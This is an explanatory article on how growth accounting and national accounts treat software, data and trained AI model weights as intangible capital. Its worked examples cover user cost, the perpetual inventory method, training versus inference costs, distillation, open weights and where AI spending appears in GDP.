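# AI as Intangible Capital: How Software and Model Weights Differ from Physical Capital in Growth Accounting

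## What is intangible capital, and how does growth accounting treat it?

Intangible capital is the stock of long-lived productive assets that have no physical form. Corrado, Haskel and colleagues (2022), in *Intangible Capital and Modern Economies*, give software, data, design, reputation, supply-chain expertise and R&D as examples. A trained AI model is a newer example. Its developer spends heavily to create it, then uses it or sells access to it for months or years, and can copy it for almost nothing. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, counted $7.6 trillion of intangible investment across 27 high- and middle-income economies in 2024, according to Digital Watch's *UN reports surge in intangible investment driven by AI and data*. Software and databases were the fastest-growing category between 2013 and 2022.

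Growth accounting divides the growth of an economy's output among more labour, more capital, and a remainder called total factor productivity (TFP). Robert Solow, Dale Jorgenson and others developed it in the 1950s and 1960s with machines, buildings and workers in mind. It can also cover software and AI models, but someone must first decide to count spending on them as investment, put a price on what the spending bought, and estimate how long the result stays useful. The share of growth that economists credit to AI depends heavily on those judgements.

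### The growth accounting equation

In the notation of Corrado, Hulten and Sichel (2005), in *Measuring Capital and Technology*, the basic equation is:

gQ = sK × gK + sL × gL + gA

The g terms are the growth rates of output (gQ), capital (gK), labour (gL) and TFP (gA). The s terms are the shares of total income that go to the owners of capital (sK) and to workers (sL). Economists take every term except gA from national accounts, then find gA by subtraction. gA therefore includes the effects of better technology and better management along with every error in the other terms, and the economist Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance".

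Suppose output grows by 3 percent in a year, hours worked by 1 percent and the capital stock by 4 percent, and that workers receive 60 percent of income and capital owners 40 percent. Labour then contributes 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 percentage points of growth and capital 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points. Together they account for 2.2 of the 3 points, and growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the remaining 0.8. Economists often do the same calculation per hour worked. Output per hour grows by 2 percent and capital per hour by 3 percent, so capital deepening, the growth of capital per hour, contributes 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points, and TFP again contributes 0.8.

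The weight on capital should be its elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 percent. Nobody observes this directly, so growth accounting uses capital's share of income instead. Solow showed that the two are equal if doubling all inputs doubles output and prices are competitive. They are equal because a firm rents machines until the last one adds only as much to output as it costs to rent. Suppose an economy has 100 machines, each renting for $4, and an output of $1,000. Capital's share is $400 out of $1,000, or 40 percent. One more machine raises capital by 1 percent and output by $4, or 0.4 percent, so the elasticity is also 0.4. Where firms have market power, the share no longer equals the elasticity, because monopoly profits inflate capital's share beyond what capital adds to production.

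These income-share weights also explain why a major technology can add little to measured growth for decades. Haskel, Bontadini and colleagues (2025) report in *AI and Productivity* that steam's share of income stayed below 1 percent for 60 years. Even rapid growth in the number of engines therefore added almost nothing to total growth. The same authors put software's share today at about 4 percent and that of all intangibles at about 25 percent. At a 4 percent share, a 10 percent rise in software capital adds 0.4 percentage points to growth.

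### How economists measure capital

Statisticians build up a capital stock from past investment. They take each year's spending on an asset and divide it by a price index (a deflator) to get a real quantity. Then they apply a rule known as the perpetual inventory formula:

stock this year = real investment this year + (1 − depreciation rate) × stock last year

With investment of 100 a year and depreciation of 20 percent, the stock is 100 in the first year, 180 in the second and 244 in the third. It levels off at 500, where yearly depreciation equals investment. If depreciation is 60 percent, the same spending builds a stock of only about 167. The depreciation rate therefore matters as much as the spending, and for intangibles it is less certain. In *Intangible Capital and U.S. Economic Growth* (2009), Corrado, Hulten and Sichel assumed yearly rates of 20 percent for R&D, 33 percent for computerised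 information other than software and 60 percent for brands, but acknowledged that economists knew relatively little about the true rates.

Machines lose value through wear and obsolescence, while intangibles lose it mostly through obsolescence and leakage. Corrado, Haskel and Jona-Lasinio (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and productivity*, give the examples of a database that goes stale as consumers change their habits and trained workers who leave the firm. They also defend depreciating intangibles at a constant percentage rate, even though a mathematical formula works as well in its tenth year as in its first. Drawing on older work by Hulten and Frank Wykoff on how assets age, they argue that many assets of any given vintage drop out of use early while a few last a long time. The average value across the whole vintage therefore falls steeply at first and then more slowly, much as it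 would at a constant rate, even if every surviving asset is as useful as ever. Because this defence depends on averaging over many assets, it is reasonable for thousands of software projects but weaker for a handful of AI models.

A stock is still only a quantity of assets, and the growth equation needs the income those assets earn. A firm that owns its machines pays no visible rent on them, so Jorgenson worked out in 1963 what the rent would have to be. Economists call it the user cost of capital:

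user cost = asset price × (required return + depreciation rate + expected rate of price decline)

An asset's user cost is the sum of the return its owner requires on the money tied up in it, the value it loses through ageing, and the value it loses as the price of new equivalents falls. If prices are rising, the last term is negative and the user cost falls. In practice, economists also add terms for taxes. With a required return of 5 percent, depreciation of 20 percent and prices falling by 10 percent a year, $1,000 worth of servers has a user cost of $350 a year. For $1,000 worth of office building, with the same required return, depreciation of 2 percent and prices rising by 2 percent, the user cost is $50 a year.

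A dollar of servers must therefore earn seven times as much as a dollar of building, or nobody would buy servers. Growth accountants weight each asset by its user cost multiplied by its stock, so a dollar of servers counts seven times as much as a dollar of building when they calculate capital growth. Assets that lose value quickly get heavy weights, which matters for AI models.

The required return is the one term in the formula that has no obvious source. Corrado and her co-authors used a procedure that Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches devised in 1967. They took all the income that does not go to labour and solved for the single rate of return at which the user costs of all assets add up to that income. This assumes that firms shift money between machines, software and brands until each earns the same return. As Corrado and colleagues acknowledged, economists in the tradition of Joseph Schumpeter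 might reject that view of the firm. Also, if an asset is missing from the list, its income is still in the total, so the procedure wrongly credits it to the assets that are on the list.

### Investment or running cost?

Accountants add an asset to the list only if they capitalise the spending that created it, meaning that they record it as investment. Otherwise, they expense the spending, treating it as a cost of the current period. In national accounts, goods and services that businesses buy and use up within the period are intermediate consumption, which statisticians subtract when they calculate GDP.

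Suppose a chain of bakeries pays a software company $1 million for an ordering system. If statisticians expense the purchase, the software company's $1 million of output is offset by the bakeries' $1 million of input, and GDP does not change. If they capitalise it, GDP is $1 million higher that year, even though the bakeries produce the same bread. The bakeries' recorded profit is also $1 million higher, because the purchase is not deducted from their revenue. In later years, the system is part of the capital stock, and growth accounting attributes a share of growth to it.

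Much software is never sold, because firms write it for their own use. When American statisticians began to capitalise software in 1999, they estimated the value of this in-house software from the wages of programmers and similar staff, assuming that half of their working time went into development. Corrado and colleagues called the method imprecise but sound in principle, since it separates time spent building something lasting from time spent keeping the business running.

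The choice makes a big difference at the scale of a whole economy. In their 2009 paper Corrado and colleagues took the American nonfarm business sector in 2000–03 and compared accounts without any intangibles to accounts with a broad list of them:

| | Without intangibles | With intangibles |
|---|---|---|
| Output, 2000–03 (yearly average) | $7,670 billion | $8,876 billion |
| Pay of workers, 2000–03 (yearly average) | $4,915 billion | $4,915 billion |
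| Labour's share of income, 2000–03 | 70.4% | 60.0% |
| Growth of output per hour, 1995–2003 (per year) | 2.78% | 3.09% |
| Contribution of capital deepening, 1995–2003 | 0.98 points | 1.68 points |
| Contribution of TFP, 1995–2003 | 1.42 points | 1.08 points |

(Changes in the skill mix of the workforce account for the rest of the growth in output per hour.)

When intangibles are counted as capital, labour's share of income drops by ten percentage points although nobody's pay has changed, because all of the newly counted income belongs to the owners of capital. Growth in output per hour rises only a little, but TFP's share of that growth falls from about half to about a third, and capital's share rises in its place. The pickup in American productivity growth in the mid-1990s is almost the same size either way, at 1.42 percentage points without intangibles and 1.45 with them. But TFP accounts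 for two-thirds of the pickup without intangibles and less than half with them. Anyone who reads TFP as a measure of technical progress would therefore reach quite different conclusions about its role in the 1990s depending on whether intangibles are counted.

### The Corrado, Hulten and Sichel framework

In their 2005 paper, Corrado, Hulten and Sichel count spending as investment if it reduces consumption now in order to increase it later. This test comes from a standard model in which households choose how much to consume in each period of their lives. Capital matters in that model only as a means of moving consumption from the present to the future, so it makes no difference whether the capital is physical. Corrado, Hulten and Sichel therefore concluded that intangibles should be treated the same way as plant and equipment.

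In practice, they counted spending as investment if its benefits lasted more than a year. An advertisement for this week's sale is a running cost, while a campaign that builds a brand may benefit the company for years. Based on research into how long advertising's effects last, they judged that about 60 percent of advertising spending was investment.

Accountants objected to treating intangibles as capital, and some of their objections are reasonable. Firms make many intangibles in-house, so there is no sale price for an auditor to check, and it is unclear what one unit of knowledge would be. Corrado and colleagues replied that firms also construct some of their own buildings, that patents and licences are sometimes bought and sold, and that something can be capital even if it is hard to measure. That settles the classification, but the numbers remain rough. In 2005 they estimated that American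 spending on intangibles in 1998–2000 was $1,220 billion a year, within a range of $1,005 billion to $1,465 billion. Part of that estimate rested on guesses about how much of their time executives spend improving the organisation.

Another objection bears more directly on AI. Much knowledge is nonrival, meaning that many people can use it at once without any of them having less of it. A bakery does not need a second copy of a recipe to bake a second loaf. One could therefore argue that an extra unit of knowledge adds nothing to output and should have no weight in the growth equation. Corrado and her co-authors answered that firms pay for a better recipe, not a second copy, and a better recipe does raise output or quality. This answer supports capitalising the spending. It gives less support to the growth-equation weights, which assume that firms invest in knowledge, as they would in ovens,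 until the last dollar just pays for itself.

The framework sorts intangibles into three groups. The table shows American businesses' average yearly investment in each group for 2000–03. It also shows which edition of the System of National Accounts (SNA), the international standard for measuring GDP, first counted the main items as investment.

| Group | What it contains | Investment | Place in the SNA |
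|---|---|---|---|
| Computerised information | Software, databases | $173 billion | Software 1993; data 2025 |
| Innovative property | Scientific R&D, mineral exploration, artistic originals, designs, new financial products | $468 billion | Mineral exploration and artistic originals 1993; R&D 2008; most design still outside |
| Economic competencies | Brands, staff training, organisation | $586 billion | Still outside |

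In the 1950s, American businesses invested about half as much in intangibles as in tangible assets. By 2000–03, they invested over a third more in intangibles than in tangibles. The largest group of intangibles was the one that official accounts left out entirely.

### When intangibles entered the official accounts

National accountants have gradually recognized these items as capital. The 1993 SNA added software, mineral exploration, and entertainment, literary and artistic originals, according to *What's New in the New System of National Accounts* (van de Ven, 2022). The 2008 edition added R&D, except where the activity clearly brings its producer no economic benefit, a rule quoted in the OECD's *New standards for compiling national accounts*.

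Sources disagree on when databases were added. Van de Ven, the lead editor of the latest revision, lists them as a 2008 addition, while Corrado and colleagues trace them to 1993 and say countries implemented the change very unevenly. Either way, the 2008 rules covered the database but not the information in it, as Singh (2025) points out.

The 2025 edition makes data a separate asset. The draft text of the United Nations' *Chapter 22* puts data and databases in the same broad class as software, and it lists AI as part of software. The UN Statistical Commission approved the change on data in early 2024. According to SNA News' *Towards the 2025 SNA* (2024), the Commission turned down a proposal to recognise marketing assets at the same meeting because of conceptual and practical concerns, and sent the idea back for more research. Brands therefore stay outside the accounts, as do staff training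 and organisational know-how.

Countries take years to adopt a new edition of the System of National Accounts. The United States began to count software as investment in 1999, six years after the standard changed, and R&D in 2013. Moving to the 2008 rules raised the level of American GDP by 3.6 percent, mainly because of R&D, according to the OECD. The UN Economic and Social Council adopted its resolution on the new edition, *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), in June 2025. In an article republished by EACCNY, a New York chamber of commerce, the International Monetary Fund has offered to help countries put the new rules into practice by 2029–30. Many of the GDP figures for the AI boom of the mid-2020s will therefore first be published under the older rules.

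### Where AI fits

*AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two ways of creating software. For Deep Blue, the IBM system that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, programmers typed in the rules of the game and the advice of grandmasters. To make an AI model with machine learning, developers instead run an algorithm that derives the rules from a large body of data.

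Training is the process in which an algorithm gradually adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, to improve a model's outputs. The weights determine what the model does, and a developer can copy them like any other file. Inference is running the trained model to produce an answer, which uses chips and electricity every time.

In growth accounting, training looks like investment, since a developer spends money now to produce output later. Model capital is the asset that training creates, together with the developer's spending on the research behind the model. Inference is current production, which uses the weights along with servers and power. Bontadini and colleagues extend this scheme to the inputs of AI laboratories, classing the computers used for training as tangible capital and the laboratories' own software and data as intangible capital. Open-source code and ideas from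 other people's research cost the laboratory nothing, so their benefits are counted in TFP.

The proposal to treat AI as capital in this way goes back to a 2021 paper by Corrado, Haskel and Jona-Lasinio, written before chatbots made AI a mass-market product. They described AI as a bundle of hardware, software and databases. Their example was facial recognition, which improved because faster computers ran better software over larger collections of images. A firm's spending on such a bundle counts as investment if the benefits last long enough. Spending on a new algorithm that searches a customer database and shows the firm how to advertise better would qualify, because the algorithm might be useful for a couple of years before customers change their behaviour.

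Official statistics split this bundle up. Statisticians record the computers as equipment and most of the software as software, but in 2021 they missed much of the value of the databases. Corrado and colleagues noted that inventing a new algorithm belongs under R&D, while applying existing tools can fall under market research or IT consulting. The framework classes those two as economic competencies, and statisticians count most spending on economic competencies as a running cost rather than investment. A company may also reorganise its work around AI, and they do not count that cost as investment either. One AI project can therefore appear in the statistics partly as equipment, partly as software or R&D, and partly as a running cost that creates no asset, even though the firm uses the results for years.

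## How do model weights differ from a machine?

A trained model is like an oven in that its owner pays for it first and then uses it to make things to sell. But a bakery that wants to bake twice as much bread needs a second oven, while an AI developer with twice as many customers does not need to train a second model. In *Capitalism without Capital* (2017), Jonathan Haskel and Stian Westlake described four properties that distinguish intangible assets from physical ones. Intangibles are scalable, since a firm can use the same one in many places at once. Their costs are sunk, because a firm in trouble can rarely sell them for what it spent. They spill over to other firms, which can imitate them. They also have synergies, meaning they are worth more in combination with other assets.

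Haskel and Westlake wrote with brands, designs and ordinary software in mind. Model weights also have all four properties, but every use of them requires a physical machine, which changes the economics considerably.

### Nonrival use and increasing returns

Intangibles consist of information, which has to be stored somewhere. Nicolas Crouzet, Janice Eberly, Andrea Eisfeldt and Dimitris Papanikolaou built their survey *The Economics of Intangible Capital* (2022), in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, around this point. How a firm stores an intangible affects how widely the firm can use it and how well it can keep others from using it. A sales technique that only one manager knows can be used in only one shop at a time. Once the manager writes it down, every shop can use it, but so can a competitor who gets hold of the manual.

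Model weights are among the easiest assets to distribute. According to *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the market research firm Sacra, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, in July 2026. At one byte per weight, the file would be 2.8 terabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive.

In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), Paul Romer worked out what such nonrival inputs do to the theory of production. Write output as F(A, X), where A is nonrival knowledge and X is all the rival inputs together, such as servers, buildings and staff. Suppose a developer runs its model in one data centre, then builds an identical data centre with an identical staff. It copies the weights across for nothing, and output doubles:

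F(A, 2X) = 2 × F(A, X)

Doubling the rival inputs doubles output, and if the developer also improves the model, output more than doubles. Production therefore has constant returns to the rival inputs but increasing returns to all inputs together.

Romer then considered what each input is paid. Under perfect competition, each input earns what its last unit adds to output. Suppose the data centre has 1,000 servers and sells $50 million worth of answers a year. One more server, with its share of the building and staff, adds $50,000. If the developer pays for all 1,000 at that rate, nothing remains of the $50 million for whoever trained the model. To recover what it spent creating a nonrival input, a firm must therefore charge more than the cost of the last unit it sells.

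This undermines the growth accounting equation, which uses each input's share of income in place of its elasticity. The elasticities of the rival inputs already add up to one, so including the elasticity of the model weights brings the total above one. Because income shares can only add up to one, at least one input's share must be smaller than its elasticity, and accountants cannot tell from the shares alone which input that is.

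Romer's replication argument assumes that the developer can buy the second data centre at the same price as the first, which has been hard during the AI boom. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough computing capacity to meet demand, even at record levels of investment. *The finances of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million AI agents running at the same time on the largest models. Anyone with the weights file could make a billion copies of it, but there would not be enough chips to run most of them.

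### Creating, copying and running a model

Model weights are expensive to create but cost almost nothing to copy. Running them costs money each time, so the total cost grows with use.

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion to train a model, and then $2 on chips and electricity for every million tokens it processes. (A token is a piece of text, usually a short word or part of a longer one, and developers price their models by the million.) The average cost then depends on how much the developer sells:

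| Tokens sold | Training cost per million | Serving cost per million | Average cost per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | $100 | $2 | $102 |
| 100 trillion | $10 | $2 | $12 |
| 1,000 trillion | $1 | $2 | $3 |
| 10,000 trillion | $0.10 | $2 | $2.10 |

If the developer charges $2, the marginal cost, its revenue covers only the chips and electricity, and it loses the whole $1 billion whether it sells 100 trillion tokens or 10,000 trillion. At $3 it breaks even after selling 1,000 trillion tokens, and at $12 after selling 100 trillion.

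For conventional software, nearly all of the cost would be in the training column, read as development cost. A company that sells a word processor pays to write it, and each customer then runs it on their own computer. The cost of adding a user is close to zero, so average cost keeps falling towards zero as the number of users grows. The weights of an AI model are like the word processor in this respect. But most customers buy a service in which the developer also supplies the computer, so the developer's average cost in the example can never fall below $2, however many customers it has.

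Developers' pricing reflects this. According to Sacra, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, earned 79 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from charges that rise with use and 21 percent from subscriptions. The subscriptions also limit use, and customers pay up to $200 a month for higher limits. Charging by use can lead to far larger bills than office software does. A consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026).

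Most of the cost of running a model is the cost of machines. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Even if all the equipment lasted ten years, the up-front cost would come to $3.8 billion a year, over four times the operating expenses. When a customer pays for an answer, a large part of the money is in effect rent on servers. Growth accounting should credit that part to tangible capital, and only the remainder can be a return on the weights.

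A flat $2 per million tokens is also a simplification. Developers reserve computing capacity months or years ahead. While some of it is idle, one more answer costs them very little, but once it is full they have to get more at the market price. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to do this in the third quarter of 2026, when it used $5.0 billion of computing capacity under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, has described both training and serving as "a really big upfront cost", in an interview quoted by R&D World. That is strictly true of training, but it is true of serving only until the contracts run out, because a developer that loses customers can then stop renting servers.

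### What AI developers spend

The example uses round numbers, and real developers rarely publish the split between creating and running their models. Epoch AI compiled this split for three companies in 2025. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from documents published when they listed their shares in January 2026. The figures for Anthropic come from press reports, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative.

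| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4,500 million | $53 million | $27 million |
| Total expenses | $9,700 million | $314 million | $312 million |
| Computing for R&D | $4,100 million (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Computing for inference | $2,700 million (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff and other | $2,900 million (30%) | $134 million (43%) | $120 million (38%) |

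Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai all spent more on computing to create models than to run them. The full cost of creating models was higher, since much of the staff bill was presumably for researchers. For every dollar spent on computing for inference, Anthropic spent about $1.50 on computing for R&D, MiniMax almost $4 and Z.ai about $20. Anthropic had by far the most customers and the lowest ratio, as one would expect if training is a fixed cost. But three companies over three different periods are weak evidence, and a developer can also have a high ratio because its customers run its models on their own servers.

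Anthropic has since published its own accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale. The filing appeared in October 2026, and an amendment with third-quarter results followed a week later. The figures below for the first half of each year are from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The third-quarter figures are from Sacra and Rijo, with the 2025 expense calculated by subtraction.

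| | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure expense | Expense per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.163 billion | $2.334 billion | $2.01 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.382 billion | $2.047 billion | $1.48 |
| First half of 2026 | $16.286 billion | $8.945 billion | $0.55 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.956 billion | $9.863 billion | $0.58 |

The accounts fit the earlier press reports fairly well. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.585 billion, close to the $4.5 billion that Epoch AI used. Epoch AI's total of $6.8 billion for computing would require spending of about $2.4 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a plausible increase from $2.0 billion in the third.

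Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, revenue grew fourteenfold while computing expense grew less than fourfold. Either a large fixed cost spread over many more customers or cheaper inference would produce this gap, and these totals cannot separate the two. The small rise in the third quarter of 2026 came mainly from the expensive short-term capacity.

Sacra points out that gross margin cannot be calculated from the computing expense alone, because that expense covers training as well as serving customers. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, such as inference. In the example above, a developer that sells 1,000 trillion tokens at $3 has a gross margin of 33 percent but zero profit, because training costs equal the remaining third of revenue.

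The total does limit the margin, however. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculated that Anthropic spent 48 cents on compute and infrastructure per dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If all of that went to serving customers, 52 cents would have been left. If only 40 percent did, as in Epoch AI's figures for 2025, the remainder would have been about 81 cents. The true figure is probably between the two, minus any non-computing costs of serving customers. Either way, serving customers cost less per dollar of revenue than in 2025, when the reported gross margin of 40 percent implied 60 cents of inference.

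The accounts also cast doubt on an earlier estimate by PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, that Anthropic's gross margin in the second quarter was about 44 percent. That margin implies serving costs of 56 cents per dollar of revenue, which is more than Anthropic spent on all its computing. The estimate can only be right if Anthropic had other large costs of serving its customers, such as payments to the cloud companies that resell its models.

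OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had higher costs relative to its sales in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, taken from audited accounts published by the press. OpenAI paid nearly half of that $34 billion to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing.

### Sunk costs and complementary assets

Money spent on training a model is much harder to recover than money spent on a machine. A bakery that closes can sell its ovens, and a data centre can rent out its servers, but training uses up electricity and months of the chips' useful life and leaves only a file. That file might in principle be worth more to a buyer than most intangibles, because a general-purpose model can write both contracts and computer programs, whereas a bakery's ordering system suits only that bakery. But the seller would be giving the buyer something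 that can be copied endlessly, and by the time a developer needs to sell, its competitors will often have a newer model.

Sunk costs also make it less plausible that every type of capital earns the same return, as is usually assumed. A developer can spend less on its next model, but it cannot recover what it spent on the last one. If that model sells badly, its owner earns a low return on it for as long as it lasts, and if it sells well, the return may be enormous. With so few AI developers, these differences are unlikely to average out.

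A developer keeps part of what it learned, even from a failure. It reuses its methods, its data and sometimes a partly trained base model in the next version. A machine such as an oven is of little help in building the next one.

Weights also depend on other assets to an unusual extent. An oven needs a baker and flour, but weights can do nothing without chips. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, noted that the company's success depends on its access to computing capacity. By November, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases had grown to about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months of the end of September. Its customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

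Other complements belong to the customers or to the firms that advise them. Sacra cites a report that the accounting firm PwC used Claude to cut an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. Somebody had to connect the model to the insurer's records and redesign the process. Growth accounting adds up the contributions of separate inputs, but it has no good way to divide this gain among the weights, the servers and the redesign, because the gain required all three.

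Customers often keep these complements when they change models. Many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and shift work between them as new releases change which model is better at a task. Sacra also cites a *Forbes* report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Spellbook kept its software and its customers. The right complements may make a model worth far more, but that does not tie them to any one model.

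### Imitation through distillation and open weights

If a thief copies a developer's model weights, the developer still has them, unlike a bakery whose oven is stolen, but somebody else can now sell the same thing. Economists call an asset excludable if its owner can stop others from using it. Romer treated excludability as separate from nonrivalry. Knowledge is always nonrival, but how excludable it is depends on law, secrecy and technology. Developers that keep their weights on their own servers and sell only the model's answers can exclude others fairly well.

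Developers cannot keep all the benefits of their research to themselves, because a model's answers carry information that helps competitors build their own models. A company that buys bread learns much less about how to build an oven. Through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, a competitor can get some of the benefit of the original developer's research for the price of the answers. That price can be small. Sacra lists Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's more expensive models, at $50 per million output tokens, so a billion tokens of answers cost $50,000. Anthropic's reported spending on training in 2025 was $4.1 billion. The comparison exaggerates how cheap imitation is, since the competitor also needs a capable model to start from, staff and computers.

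Developers' terms of service generally forbid customers to use outputs for distillation. To enforce these terms, a developer has to find the customers who break them and give up the revenue from them. Anthropic estimated that customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms in any way, not just through distillation, brought in 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

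Other developers deliberately give up exclusion by publishing their weights. Anyone can then download and run them, and nobody can recall the copies. Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3, and American companies such as Fireworks now run the model on their own servers and sell access to it without repeating the original training. Cursor, which makes a tool for programmers, also avoided repeating Moonshot's training by building its Composer 2.5 model on an earlier Moonshot release.

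Open weights are the closest AI equivalent of the old word processor. The developer pays to create the model, somebody else pays to run it, and the developer's cost for one more user is close to zero. But the companies running the same weights have no training to pay for, so competition between them can push the price down towards the cost of serving. In the worked example that would be $2, which leaves nothing for the developer who spent the $1 billion, so it has to earn money in some other way. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms, which include companies that publish their weights, make money from consumer apps, licensing, cloud services and advertising as well as from selling access to models. Together they earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

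Open weights also limit what other developers can charge. Matt Rogers, the chief executive of Mill, told Axios that some open models "are as good without the price tag" and called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models existential. That is one executive's opinion, and open weights were evidently not a good enough substitute for everyone, since Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026.

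Spillovers complicate growth accounting because one organization's spending raises another's output. A firm's output gains from using a free model count as TFP, as do gains from open-source code, even though the model's developer paid for the training.

### Loss of value without wear

Unlike a machine, model weights do not wear out with use, and are the same after processing a thousand trillion tokens as on the day training ended. They lose value through obsolescence, as other intangibles do, but this can happen within months. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, reported that over 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue came from models no more than six months old. This is partly due to the company's rapid growth, since many of its customers were new and had little reason to start with an old model. The figure also overstates the developer's loss, because old Claude models compete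 mostly with new ones, which build on part of the earlier research.

Model prices also fall. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts together lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. The older models could still do the same work as in the spring, but customers could now get it done for less.

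Because this loss of value does not depend on use, the owner of a set of weights cannot preserve their value by using them less. A bakery can expect its oven to last longer if it runs at half capacity, but a model left idle for six months is still six months out of date. The developer therefore has an incentive to sell as many tokens as it can while the model is new, at any price above the cost of serving them.

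## Where does spending on an AI model appear in GDP?

Statisticians can calculate GDP by adding up final spending, which is consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. They can also add up the value added of every producer, meaning its output minus its intermediate consumption. Both methods should give the same total. Spending on AI therefore adds to GDP directly only if it is final spending rather than intermediate consumption. A household's chatbot subscription counts entirely as final consumption, but if a law firm subscribes to the same chatbot, statisticians subtract the cost from the value of the firm's legal work.

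The table gives the usual treatment of each kind of spending under the 2025 SNA. An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model, usually for a charge per token.

| Spending | Recorded as | Direct addition to GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Investment in equipment | The price, minus the imported part |
| Data centre buildings | Investment in structures | The price, minus the imported part |
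| Training a model in-house | Investment in software or R&D | The cost of training |
| Preparing lasting training data in-house | Investment in data, or part of the model's cost | The cost of preparation |
| API access for a business | Usually intermediate consumption | None |
| Chatbot subscription for a household | Consumption | The price, minus the imported part |
| Consultants who reorganise a business around AI | Intermediate consumption | None |
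| The firm's own staff doing the same work | Nothing beyond their wages | None |

"None" refers only to the spending itself. If a business produces more because it bought API access or reorganised itself, the extra output counts towards GDP.

### Chips, data centres and imports

A cloud company that buys servers and constructs a building for them is investing in equipment and structures, just like a bakery that buys ovens. But much of the equipment is imported. If the company spends $100 million on servers, of which $80 million pays for imports, investment rises by $100 million and imports by $80 million, so GDP rises by only $20 million.

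Anyone who quotes the growth of AI investment without subtracting imports therefore exaggerates how much it added to GDP. In a January 2026 study of the American AI boom, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga found that investment had given demand a large boost, but that its contribution to GDP growth was smaller after they subtracted imported hardware.

The correction is hard to make precisely. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, looked for suitable data on behalf of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles American GDP. Official trade statistics have dozens of categories for semiconductors, but all of them mix AI chips with other chips. Chip companies such as Nvidia report revenue in their annual reports, but do not always separate American production from foreign production. An estimate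 of AI imports therefore depends on judgement about which imports are for AI.

Importing the servers reduces how much the purchase adds to GDP that year, but not how much it adds to the capital stock. The cloud company has $100 million worth of new servers wherever they were made, and growth accounting credits the services of all of them to capital in later years. A building boom can therefore add little to GDP while it lasts, even if the capital it creates contributes a lot to growth afterwards.

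Statisticians also have to decide who counts as the owner of rented servers. In its draft chapter on digitalisation for the 2025 SNA, the United Nations treats a cloud customer as the economic owner of a server if the customer has a long-term contract for dedicated access and bears the operating risk. This could matter a great deal for AI developers, which rent much of their computing capacity for years at a time. If a contract meets these conditions, the servers count as the developer's investment, and its payments for them no longer count as intermediate consumption. Total investment is the same either way, but the developer's value added is higher and the cloud company's is lower. Statisticians would need to know the contracts' terms to apply the rule.

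### A worked example of training

Statisticians call training a model for one's own use own-account production. The lab does not sell the model, so there is no price to record. Statisticians instead value the model at its market price if they can estimate one, and otherwise at what it cost to produce.

Suppose a lab sells $60 million worth of AI services in a year. It buys $50 million of computing for training and $20 million for inference, and pays $20 million in wages, of which $15 million goes to the people who develop the model. The model therefore cost 50 + 15 = $65 million to create. In millions of dollars, the lab's accounts are:

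| | Training expensed | Training capitalised |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of AI services | 60 | 60 |
| Model produced for own use | 0 | 65 |
| Total output | 60 | 125 |
| Intermediate consumption (computing) | 70 | 70 |
| **Value added** | **−10** | **55** |
| Wages | 20 | 20 |
| Operating surplus | −30 | 35 |

If statisticians expense the training, the lab appears to use up more than it produces, even though it ends the year with a new model. If they capitalise the training, the model counts as part of the lab's output, and value added rises by the full $65 million.

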